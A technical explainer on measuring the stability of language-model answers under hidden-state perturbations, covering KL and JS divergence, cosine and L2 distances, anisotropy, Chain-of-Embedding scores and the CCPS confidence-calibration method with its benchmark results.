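KL is thus the log-probability drop minus its first-order estimate. At step 1 the drop is 0.626 and the estimate is 0.394, and their difference, apart from rounding, is the KL of 0.231. Khanmohammadi and colleagues record the drop, the gradient's length and KL as separate features. Averaged over their five steps, KL must equal the average drop minus 12 times the gradient's length, apart from rounding. The average KL therefore adds no information to the other two features, although including it may still help their classifier. JS has no equivalent formula in terms of the drop and the gradient's length.

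### Flips at low divergence, and high divergence without a flip

Moving a two-token distribution from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the answer at a KL of only 0.0008 nats. Moving it from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.70, 0.30) does not change the answer, although the KL of 0.31 is almost 400 times as large. Mishra and colleagues also found that probabilities can shift without changing the answer when they asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of an object. The model correctly answered 36.0 J whether the floor area mentioned in the problem was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but the probability of that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest area than with the smallest.

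There is, however, a minimum KL below which no flip is possible. To find it, look for the distribution q that is closest to p but no longer has p's top token strictly ahead. Call the top two probabilities p1 and p2. The cheapest change stops at a tie, because KL increases if q moves any further. It also leaves all other tokens alone, because changing them would add to KL without helping the runner-up. The closest q therefore gives each of the top two tokens (p1 + p2)/2. Catching up is more expensive for a token with a lower starting probability, so no other competitor offers a cheaper flip. Substituting this q into the KL formula gives

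least KL = p1 ln(2p1 / (p1 + p2)) + p2 ln(2p2 / (p1 + p2)) = (p1 + p2) × (ln 2 - H(p1 / (p1 + p2)))

where H(x) = -x ln x - (1 - x) ln(1 - x) is the entropy of a two-way choice, in nats. For A and B, the top two tokens have a combined probability of 0.987 and A's share of it is 0.731. The entropy of that split is 0.582, so the least KL is 0.987 × (0.693 - 0.582), or about 0.11 nats. Along the gradient, the tie at a step of 0.708 comes at a KL of 0.113, barely above this minimum of 0.109.

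Felicio's bound on total variation leads to a similar but weaker result. By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least twice the square of the total variation. A flip requires a total variation of at least half the probability gap, so it requires a KL of at least half the gap squared. This bound is 0.104 for A and B. For (0.99, 0.01) it is 0.48, below the exact minimum of 0.64.

KL(q‖p) has its own minimum. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derived it for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes. In that limit their formula becomes

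least KL(q‖p) = -ln(1 - (√p1 - √p2)²)

or 0.118 nats for A and B. Li and colleagues used such minimums to guarantee an image classifier's label. They add random noise to the image many times and count how often each label comes up. The noise limits how much divergence an attacker can cause with a change of a given length. If that limit is below the minimum for a flip, no attack of that length can change the most frequent label.

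A KL below the minimum rules out a flip, but even a large KL does not prove that one occurred. A perturbation that raised A's probability to 0.98 and left B and C with 0.01 each would have a KL of 0.65 nats, six times the minimum, yet A would be further ahead than before. Steps along the loss gradient avoid this problem because they always lower A's probability, but random perturbations and changes to the prompt can raise it.

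The minimum also varies greatly between answers. It is 0.0002 nats for (0.51, 0.49) and 0.64 for (0.99, 0.01), so a single KL cut-off for all answers is a poor test for flips. Dividing the KL by the minimum for that answer would be better. This ratio is 4 for the first of the two-token examples, which flips, and about 0.5 for the second, which guarantees that the answer stayed the same.

### What one sampled token reveals

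If a fair coin toss decides whether we draw a token from the original distribution or the perturbed one, JS is the mutual information between the token and the toss. This is the average amount by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the toss. The toss has an entropy of ln 2, so JS can't be larger than that.

At step 1, the token provides 0.084 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which state produced it. The best strategy is to guess the original state after seeing A and the perturbed state after seeing B or C, which is right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. JS divergence also extends to more than two distributions, so it can measure disagreement within an ensemble of noisy runs.

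This interpretation assumes that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. If it always picks the top token instead, the original state at step 1 always gives A and the perturbed one always gives B, so one token identifies the state with certainty. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) has a JS divergence of only 0.0002 nats and would alter at most about 2% of sampled answers, but it changes the answer every time under top-token selection.

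### Which tokens to include

Both divergences add up changes over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have no bearing on the answer. For example, if a multiple-choice question has the options A and B, but the model is more likely to begin its response with "The" or "Option" than with a letter, both divergences include changes in the probabilities of "The" and "Option".

| State | A | B | "The" | "Option" | KL, all tokens | KL, A and B only |
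|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 | - | - |
| Openings swapped | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Options swapped | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.081 |

The last column uses the probabilities of A and B rescaled to add up to 1 in each state. Over all tokens, the swap between opening words has a KL about 26 times that of the swap between options, but only the swap between options changes which option is more probable.

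An exact formula separates the two kinds of change. If the options have a total probability of M originally, then

KL over all tokens = KL of the split between options and other tokens + M × KL within the options + (1 - M) × KL within the other tokens

Wang and colleagues use this kind of decomposition to check for side effects when they change a model's hidden state to favour, for example, "runs" over "run". They measure KL only within the tokens that the change was not meant to affect. For the same intended change on GPT-2 Small, five existing methods caused more of this unwanted KL than theirs did, with medians ranging from 1.4 to 6.5 times as much.

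Restricting KL to the options discards the first term of the formula. If a perturbation makes the model start a refusal, the options' total probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while their proportions stay the same. KL within the options would then be zero, but KL over all tokens would be at least 1.76 nats. A sensible compromise is to keep the options separate and combine all other tokens into one "other" category. KL then captures the loss of probability from the options but ignores how probability shifts among the other tokens.

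Tokens that express the same option, such as "A" with and without a leading space, should also be combined before computing a divergence. Otherwise, a shift from one to the other counts as a change. Combining tokens cannot increase KL or JS. *Randomized Smoothing* uses the general form of this rule, the data processing inequality, for the Rényi divergences. The rule also helps when a model's provider reveals only the most probable tokens. If both lists cover the same tokens, combining the rest into "other" gives a lower bound on the true divergence. Rescaling the listed probabilities to add up to 1 gives no such bound. In the table, rescaling increases the KL of the options swap from 0.008 to 0.081.

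For open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of options, Mishra and colleagues defined a JS measure over whole answers, averaged over all pairs of versions of a problem, but did not evaluate it. Estimating the probabilities of the possible answers would require either repeated sampling or a restricted list of candidates, and both add computation and error. They instead used the drop in the correct answer's log-probability, which needs only one pass through the model per version but can be computed only if the correct answer is already known.

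Entesari and colleagues write the KL between two distributions over whole responses as a sum of token-level KLs, each averaged over the texts that could precede that position. For KL(p‖q), the original model generates those texts, so summing the token-level KLs along one answer sampled at random from that model gives an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL. Khanmohammadi and colleagues generated their open-ended answers by always taking the most probable token, so a sum along one of those answers would describe only that one path.

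JS doesn't add up across tokens in this way. A JS of 0.05 at each of 100 positions sums to 5 nats, but the JS between the two distributions over whole answers can't exceed 0.693. For long answers, the average JS per token and the largest JS at any position are still interpretable, unlike the sum.

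## Cosine similarity and L2 distance of hidden states and logits

KL and JS divergence compare the probabilities before and after a perturbation. Cosine similarity and L2 distance instead compare the vectors that produce those probabilities, either the final hidden states or the logits. For two vectors a and b with the same number of entries,

L2(a, b) = √(Σ_i (a_i - b_i)²)

cos(a, b) = (Σ_i a_i b_i) / (|a| × |b|)

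where |a| is the length of a. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. If a vector doubles in length without turning, the cosine stays at 1, but the L2 distance equals the vector's original length.

In the three-token example, steps along the gradient give these values:

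| Step s | L2, hidden states | Cosine, hidden states | L2, logits | Cosine, logits | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.62 | 0.983 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0.895 | 1.24 | 0.916 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 0.630 | 2.49 | 0.600 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 0.092 | 6.22 | -0.163 | B |

### A distance fixed in advance

The second column repeats the first because, if d has length 1, h and h + s·d are exactly s apart, whatever the prompt, answer or model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues record the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the L2 distance between hidden states over their five steps, which run from 4 to 20. Apart from rounding, the minimum is 4, the maximum is 20 and the mean is 12 for every token, and the standard deviation is also always the same. The only exception is when the gradient is exactly zero, so the state doesn't move and all four values are 0. That happens when the token's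 probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, so the probability already gives the same information.

The hidden-state cosine does vary between inputs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between h and d. Then

cos(h, h + s·d) = (|h| + s c) / √(|h|² + 2 s c |h| + s²)

so for a given step, only the length of h and its angle to d matter. If h and d are at right angles, a step of 20 gives a cosine of 0.707 when h has length 20 and 0.981 when h has length 100. The longer state looks more stable even if both answers have the same flip distance.

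The angle turns out to be a combination of familiar quantities. The dot product of h and the gradient J is the average logit, weighted by probability, minus the logit of the original token t. Substituting the definitions of softmax and entropy gives

h · J = -ln p_t - H

and therefore c = (-ln p_t - H) / (|h| × |J|). In the example, -ln p_A is 0.327 and H is 0.645, so h · J is -0.318. Dividing by the two lengths, 2.236 and 0.394, gives c = -0.361. For a top token, c is never positive, because the entropy is an average of -ln p_v over all tokens and the top token has the smallest value. The gradient step therefore starts out at right angles to h or partly backwards. This makes sense, since shortening h moves all logits towards zero and flattens the distribution.

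Khanmohammadi and colleagues already record the token's log-probability, the entropy, and the lengths of h and J. For steps taken after normalisation, these four numbers and the step size exactly determine the hidden-state cosine. If the cosine is included, their classifier may not need to learn the formula, but the cosine adds no evidence about the answer.

The L2 distance between logits is more informative because it equals s × |Wd|, and |Wd| depends on the direction. The distance is large when the step changes many logits or changes a few by a lot. However, CCPS omits this measure and includes only the cosine similarity of the logits.

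### Constants and unlikely tokens

Adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. At step 1 in the example, the logits move from (2, 1, -2) to about (1.26, 1.67, -1.26), with a cosine of 0.916. If we add 10 to all six numbers, the cosine rises to 0.998, which would suggest almost no change, but the probabilities, the KL of 0.231 and the flip from A to B are the same as before.

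This change doesn't affect the L2 distance, because the 10 cancels when we subtract one set of logits from the other. But other changes can affect the distance even though they leave the softmax probabilities the same. Suppose we add the vector (0, 5) to each row of W. Every hidden state still gives the same probabilities, since all its logits change by the same amount. The logits rise by 5 for the original state and by 8.36 for the perturbed one, so the L2 distance between them grows from 1.24 to 6.33.

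Subtracting each set's average logit from that set before comparing the two solves both problems. In the example, the cosine is then 0.931 and the L2 distance is 1.18, regardless of any constant added to all the logits in a set. The centred cosine is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of logits.

Even after centring, both measures give every token equal weight. For small steps, KL is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, whereas the squared L2 distance is the unweighted sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation moves the logits of 50,000 very unlikely tokens by 0.1 each, half of them up and half down, the L2 distance is 22.4 but the output distribution barely changes. If the top token's logit is 1 above the runner-up's, lowering it by slightly more than 0.5 and raising the runner-up's by the same amount changes the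 answer at an L2 distance of only about 0.71.

A small enough L2 distance between the logits can rule out a flip. The top token's logit and a rival's must close the margin between them for the answer to flip, and the L2 distance is smallest when each moves half the margin. A flip therefore requires an L2 distance of at least the margin divided by √2, or 0.707 in the example.

### The same model in other coordinates

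Hidden states have a further ambiguity, because the numbers in h have no meaning apart from W. Take any invertible matrix A, replace h by Ah, and replace W by W times the inverse of A. The logits are unchanged:

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

The two versions of the model give identical probabilities for every prompt, but their hidden states differ in length and in the angles between them. For example, suppose A multiplies the first entry of h by 10. The original state becomes (20, 1), and the state after a step of 1 becomes about (12.6, 1.67). The change then looks smaller by hidden-state cosine similarity, which rises from 0.895 to 0.997, but larger by L2 distance, which rises from 1 to 7.4. The change in the output is the same in both versions.

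Most choices of A change both the cosine similarity and the L2 distance. A rotation preserves both, and multiplying all entries by the same number preserves only the cosine similarity.

The learned weights in the final normalisation step act as a matrix of this kind, because merging them into W changes no output. A researcher who measures h just before the model applies these weights, rather than just after, is therefore choosing a different A, which changes both the cosine and the distance.

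The choice of coordinates also changes the effect of a perturbation of fixed length. In the new coordinates, the gradient has a different direction, and the flip distance along it is 0.995 instead of 0.708. A step of 0.8 along the gradient would flip the answer in the original version of the model but not in the new one. The values of hidden-state measures are therefore hard to compare between models. Within one model, the coordinates are the same for every answer, so a classifier trained on that model can still find a useful pattern in these measures.

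### Why distance does not determine the effect

Even in fixed coordinates, two changes of the same size can differ in whether they change the top token. Multiplying the final hidden state h by a positive number multiplies all logits by that number, so their order can't change. In the example, shrinking h to a tenth of its length moves it by 2.01 and lowers A's probability from 0.72 to 0.39, but A is still the top token. A step of only 0.707 in the right direction is enough to produce a tie.

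Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, prove a more general result. They run a model on a question and on a rewording of it, and take the difference between the two hidden states at an earlier layer (δ_a) and at a later one (δ_b). The gain is the length of δ_b divided by that of δ_a. Any later difference can be split into a part along δ_a and a part at right angles to it:

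δ_b = (1 + q) δ_a + ρ |δ_a| r

where r has length 1 and is perpendicular to δ_a. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|δ_b| = |δ_a| × √((1 + q)² + ρ²)

so r affects neither the size of the change nor the gain. Now consider any output that is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with weights g, such as the difference between two logits. Its change is

g · δ_b = (1 + q) g · δ_a + ρ |δ_a| g · r

and the last term does depend on r. Unless g lies entirely along δ_a or ρ is zero, one choice of r raises the output and the opposite choice lowers it. Knowing q, ρ, the size and the gain is therefore not enough to determine the effect.

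In the three-token example, let δ_a = (0.5, 0.5), q = 0 and ρ = 2. The two possible directions for r give δ_b = (1.5, -0.5) and δ_b = (-0.5, 1.5). Both have length 1.58 and a gain of 2.24. Adding the first to h = (2, 1) puts A ahead of B by 3, while adding the second puts B ahead by 1.

This proof shows only that direction can matter. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does in practice, using 72 cases where a rewording had changed the answer of the open model Qwen3-32B from right to wrong. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the hidden state halfway back towards the state for the original wording, which corrected 51.4% of the answers. Random moves of the same length corrected 2.78%, and random moves perpendicular to the first move corrected 1.56%.

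That comparison is slightly biased against the random moves, because no other move of the same length brings the state as close to the original. A second experiment avoids this bias. For 44 questions with both a failed and a successful rewording, Hu and colleagues replaced r in one with the corresponding direction from the other, keeping δ_a, q and ρ fixed. Directions from successful rewordings corrected 75% of the failures, compared with about 39% for random directions matched for the size of the edit. Directions from failed rewordings made 34.1% of correct answers wrong, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

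Random directions often succeed, apparently because many failures depend on one harmful direction and replacing it with almost any other helps. A correct answer, however, rarely becomes wrong unless the perturbation is targeted. These percentages aren't typical rates, because the questions were chosen for being affected by rewording. Size and gain still help predict changed answers when combined with the margin, but they omit direction, which can decide the outcome.

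Bringing a hidden state closer to the original doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In Gemma 4 31B, another open model, Hu and colleagues pushed hidden states in directions borrowed from other questions, then compared these pushes with their mirror images. Both pushes in each pair had the same length and left the state equally far from the original at layer 38. When the answer had failed and the direction came from a different kind of rewording, the mirrored pushes reduced the distance at layer 45 by 2.17 on average, compared with 0.92 for the borrowed ones. But the mirrored pushes corrected 3 of 96 answers, while the borrowed pushes corrected 5.

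### Rotation and rescaling inside the model

Rescaling can do more damage at earlier layers than at the final state, because many computations follow. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either rotated or rescaled the hidden states in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They chose the rotation angle and scaling factor so that both changes moved the states by the same L2 distance. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the average next-token loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. At a distance of 20, which is close to the length of the states, the ratio was only 1.4.

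Whether rescaling or rotating the hidden states did more damage depended on the measure and the model. On pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", a rescaling of distance 5 lowered the model's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while a rotation lowered it by 1.6. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which normalises its hidden states differently, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. Cosine similarity ignores rescaling, so it isn't a safe replacement for L2 distance in the middle of a network.

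### Random directions as a baseline

A debate about sparse autoencoders shows how much direction matters when comparing perturbations of equal size. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximately reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the original and new outputs. He then repeated the test with random points at the same L2 distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points.

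This could mean that autoencoders lose something especially important, or that random directions are unusually harmless. The model's activations aren't spread evenly across directions, so a random step mostly moves along directions that rarely carry information. Gurnee listed this second explanation as possible, and some commenters on the post favoured it.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the autoencoder errors with better baselines. One was the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts, and the other was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Both changed the output more than evenly distributed noise of the same length. At layer 6, they produced nearly the same KL divergence as the autoencoder errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024)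 summarises this as the effect disappearing, which is slightly too strong because Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers that they did not explain.

At the same L2 distance, noise that imitates the differences between real activations is therefore a harder stability test than evenly distributed noise. The distance also has to be judged against the scale of the activations in the perturbed layer. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, two real activations are about 82 apart on average, so a step of 10 is fairly small. The same step would be large in the layers of Pythia-410M that Vardhan and Teja perturbed, where hidden states have lengths of about 15 to 25.

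### Anisotropy

The uneven spread of hidden states is called anisotropy, and it especially distorts cosine similarity. Suppose two hidden states each have 768 entries, where the first entry is 100 in both and every other entry is 1 or -1 at random. Their cosine similarity is about 0.93, even though 767 of the 768 entries are unrelated. If the signs of all 767 small entries in one state are reversed, the new state still has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original.

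Real models have such entries. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews work on them, including reports of single dimensions with values in the thousands. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called them rogue dimensions and showed that they dominate cosine similarity. To correct for this, they standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

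*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen hidden states in 21 models, measured at the layer where each model mixed languages most. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In a model where the average is 0.99, a cosine of 0.98 between the hidden states before and after a perturbation is not evidence of stability, because states from unrelated sentences are typically more similar than that. The average may be different at the final hidden state, so a researcher using that state would have to measure it there.

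A high average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states can have different causes. The average was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, but 98% of the variance lay in two directions in Qwen3-8B and in 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. A large offset shared by all hidden states is enough to make them look alike, however widely they vary around it. Subtracting the average state removes the offset but doesn't help if a few directions still dominate what remains. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting both the average cosine and the number of directions that hold most of the variance.

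Standardising also removes part of the ambiguity about coordinates, since it cancels any rescaling of individual dimensions. But it does not show which dimensions affect the answer, because that depends on W, which hidden-state measures do not use. A large entry of h that raises all logits equally does not change the softmax output, even if it contributes heavily to the cosine, while a small entry may determine which of the top two tokens ranks first.

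### Distances within a single run

Some confidence scores use cosine similarity and L2 distance between hidden states from a single unperturbed run. They compare different layers or different tokens, whereas a stability test compares the same position in two runs. A large distance between layers means that the model transformed its input a great deal, but it does not directly measure whether a small perturbation would change the answer.

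The Chain-of-Embedding score is an example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states over all tokens of an answer, separately at each layer. This gives a chain of vectors x_0, x_1, ..., x_L, from the embeddings to the last layer. For each pair of neighbours, they compute the L2 distance M_l and the angle A_l, which is the arccosine of the cosine similarity. One version of the score is

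CoE-R = (1/L) × Σ_l (M_l / M_total - A_l / A_total)

where M_total and A_total are the distance and angle between the first and last vectors. The other version, CoE-C, treats each pair as an arrow of length M_l at angle A_l. It adds up the arrows and divides the length of the sum by L. A higher score is meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be correct. The formulas are based on an observation from Qwen2-7B, where chains for correct answers had longer relative distances and smaller relative angles than chains for wrong ones. The method needs no labelled answers and almost no extra computation.

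CoE-C doesn't record where the chain goes. For example, one chain could have three vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and another could have three at 0, 30 and 0 degrees. Only the second chain returns to its starting point, but both have two steps of length 0.518 and angle 30 degrees, so CoE-C is 0.518 for both. In real models, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that have identical CoE-C scores even though their hidden states follow clearly different paths through the layers.

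The pattern also doesn't hold for every model and task. With Llama 3.1 8B, Srey and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.47 for CoE-R and 0.57 for CoE-C across their datasets, compared with 0.67 for the entropy of the output distribution. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CoE-R scored 0.32, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

Srey and colleagues replace the steps between neighbouring layers with circular variance. They scale the vector at each layer to length 1, average these vectors, and subtract the length of the average from 1. The squared length of that average is the mean cosine over all pairs of layers, so the measure also depends on whether the chain returns to an earlier direction. On average, circular variance ranked answers better than either CoE score. Their complete method, which adds other features and trains a classifier on labelled answers, reached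 an average AUROC of 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B.

*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Structural Confidence, a method that measures distances between tokens instead of layers. Its 70 features include the L2 distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens and a histogram of the distances between all pairs of tokens. A trained classifier turns these features into a confidence score. Yang and colleagues describe the features as signs of internal stability, but the hidden states come from BERT, a much smaller model that processes the question and the answer after the answer is written. The method uses BERT because commercial models usually don't reveal their hidden states. Two language models that give the same answer to the same question therefore receive the same score, even if one was nearly certain and the other was guessing.

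## Combining the measures into a confidence score: the CCPS method

CCPS, short for Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability, combines nearly all the measures described so far into one confidence score. For each token of an answer, Khanmohammadi and colleagues perturb the final hidden state and record 75 numbers. A small neural network then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, and the language model itself is left unchanged.

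The network learns from answers labeled right or wrong, and the labels don't record whether rewording the question, or any other disturbance, would change the answer. Its inputs include flips at the final hidden state, but it predicts only correctness. CCPS therefore doesn't have to assume that stable answers are correct. If most stable answers in the training data were wrong, the network would learn to give stable answers lower scores. Its AUROC also measures only how well it predicts correctness.

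### From a token to 75 features

CCPS moves the final hidden state along the loss gradient to distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. These distances are the same for every model and set of questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stopped at 20 because the outputs of all their models began to degrade into noise at about that distance. They chose five steps to balance detail against computation.

The features come in four groups.

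| Group | Measures | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Original state | Log-probability, probability and logit of the token; probability and logit of the top token; entropy; margin in logits and in probabilities; length and standard deviation of the logits; length of h; whether the token is the top token | 12 |
| Whole perturbation | Length of the gradient; flip distance; normalised total of the log-probability drops | 3 |
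| Perturbed state | Log-probability, probability and logit of the token; probability and logit of the top token; entropy; logit margin; length of the logits | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Comparison | Log-probability drop; flip indicator; KL; JS; cosine similarity of the logits; cosine similarity and L2 distance of the hidden states | 7 × 4 = 28 |

Each measure in the last two groups has five values, one per step. CCPS keeps their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. For a token with a flip distance of 10, for example, the flip indicator is 0 at the first two steps and 1 at the other three, so the four features are 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.49.

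How much these features overlap depends on whether the perturbation comes before or after the final normalisation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't explicitly say which, but their formula applies the output matrix directly to the hidden state, which gives the model's real logits only if the state is already normalised. They also used the Hugging Face Transformers library, which returns the last hidden state after normalisation for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The exact formulas for the output layer should therefore apply.

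If they do, and if the model always picks its top token, many features follow from others.

| Features | Number | What they follow from |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance of the hidden states | 4 | Step lengths alone |
| Cosine similarity of the hidden states | 4 | Log-probability, entropy, lengths of h and of the gradient |
| Log-probability drop | 4 | Original and perturbed log-probabilities |
| KL: minimum, maximum and mean | 3 | Log-probability drop and length of the gradient |
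| Flip indicator | 4 | Flip distance |
| Perturbed logit of the token: minimum, maximum and standard deviation | 3 | Its mean and the original logit |
| Perturbed probability: minimum and maximum | 2 | Perturbed log-probability |
| Original probability and probability margin | 2 | Log-probability and logit margin |
| Top token's original probability and logit; whether the token is the top token | 3 | The token's own probability and logit |

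The flip indicator is in the table because a token that loses first place on a straight path can't regain it. The token's lead over each rival changes linearly along the path, so a rival that overtakes it stays ahead. KL and the drop both grow with every step, so both are always smallest at step 4 and largest at step 20.

At least 29 of the 75 features therefore add no information, apart from rounding differences, so CCPS measures fewer than 75 different properties of the model.

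### From features to a score

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so the network receives one set of 75 features. An encoder with four layers compresses them to 64, 32, 16 and then 8 numbers, and the last 8 are called the embedding. A classifier expands the embedding to 48 numbers, then reduces it to 24, 12 and 2. A softmax over the last two gives the probabilities of "wrong" and "right", and the probability of "right" is the confidence score. The encoder and classifier together have 9,542 trainable parameters.

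For open-ended answers, which have one set of features per token, the encoder uses convolutions, small filters that slide along the answer and process three neighbouring positions at a time. It keeps only the largest value from each filter, so answers of any length produce an embedding of the same size. This version has about 22,000 parameters.

Training has two stages. In the first, 5,000 training steps teach the encoder to place correct answers close together and wrong answers further away. If e and e' are the embeddings of two correct answers and f is that of a wrong one, the loss is

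max(0, γ - (|e - f| - |e - e'|))

where γ is the required margin. With γ = 1, a distance of 0.8 to the wrong answer and 0.3 to the correct one gives a loss of 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the wrong answer is further away than the correct one by at least γ. In the second stage, another 5,000 steps train the encoder and classifier together to predict whether each answer is right.

Training takes little computation because there are few parameters, but the parameter count doesn't reflect the work of computing the features. For Llama 3.1 8B, W contains about 525 million numbers. The gradient takes one multiplication by W, and the five perturbed states take one each, for a total of about 3.2 billion elementary multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a full pass through the model. Most of this work is avoidable, because W(h + s·d) = z + s·Wd. After computing Wd once, a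 program can get all five sets of logits by scaling and adding, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 billion.

### Results on four models

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5-32B. They trained a separate scorer for each model and answer format. The training questions, about 18,600 per format, came from 16 public datasets on subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension. The multiple-choice collection is called CT-CHOICE and the open-ended one CT-OE.

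The test questions came from other sources. The first test used MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The second used MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 harder questions in 14 subjects, often with more than four options. The third used the MMLU questions without their options, so each model had to write an answer of up to 30 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it matched the reference answer. Accuracy varied widely between tests, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 64.4% on MMLU, 34.4% on MMLU-Pro and 30.1% on the open-ended version.

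The main comparisons were with two other trained methods, LitCab and Calibration-Tuning. LitCab adds a layer that adjusts the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and computes its score from the adjusted probabilities of the answer's tokens. Calibration-Tuning fine-tunes the language model to classify its own answers as correct or incorrect. LitCab trains 525 to 779 million parameters, depending on the model, and Calibration-Tuning trains 4 to 10 million. All values in the table are percentages.

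| Test | Model | ECE, CCPS | ECE, LitCab | ECE, Calibration-Tuning | AUROC, CCPS | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, Calibration-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 6.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen 14B | 6.3 | 45.6 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | Mistral 24B | 5.8 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen 32B | 6.3 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 82.8 | 67.2 | 51.6 |
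| MMLU-Pro | Llama 8B | 4.5 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 14B | 4.2 | 49.7 | 20.4 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 56.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral 24B | 4.5 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 77.2 | 60.1 | 54.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 32B | 4.6 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| Open-ended | Llama 8B | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Open-ended | Qwen 14B | 6.7 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| Open-ended | Mistral 24B | 6.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
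| Open-ended | Qwen 32B | 8.7 | 28.4 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 56.3 |

CCPS has the lowest ECE in every row. It does not always lead in ranking, where it ties with LitCab for Llama on MMLU and is behind Calibration-Tuning for two models on open-ended questions. For every model, its AUROC is 8 to 16 points lower on open-ended questions than on MMLU.

Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE, because averaging the errors within a bin before squaring them can only make the result smaller. For LitCab with Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, an ECE of 43.2% requires a Brier score of at least 0.187, but the paper reports 0.159. The LitCab figures for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU are inconsistent in the same way. At least one number in each pair must be wrong, so the very large calibration gains over LitCab for these models on MMLU are unreliable. The figures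 for Llama and Mistral pass this check.

The ECE values are also averages over subjects, and subjects with few questions inflate them. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 10% on 100 questions if its values were spread evenly over ten bins, because the accuracy of ten answers varies a lot by chance. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 3%. The average subject has 246 questions in MMLU and 859 in MMLU-Pro, which may explain why CCPS appears better calibrated on MMLU-Pro, the harder test.

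The Brier score can be used to compare CCPS with a trivial method that gives every answer the same confidence. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, a constant confidence of a gives a Brier score of a(1 - a). For Mistral on MMLU-Pro, this would be 0.248, and CCPS did substantially better at 0.186. For Llama on open-ended questions, the trivial method would get about 0.210, and CCPS got 0.202. The comparison is approximate because the CCPS figures are averages over subjects, but it suggests that a low ECE on open-ended questions mostly reflects a good estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

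Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report that CCPS increases "accuracy" by 5 percentage points on average. "Accuracy" here must mean the share of answers that a method correctly classifies as right or wrong, because CCPS never changes an answer and so can't increase the number of questions the models answer correctly.

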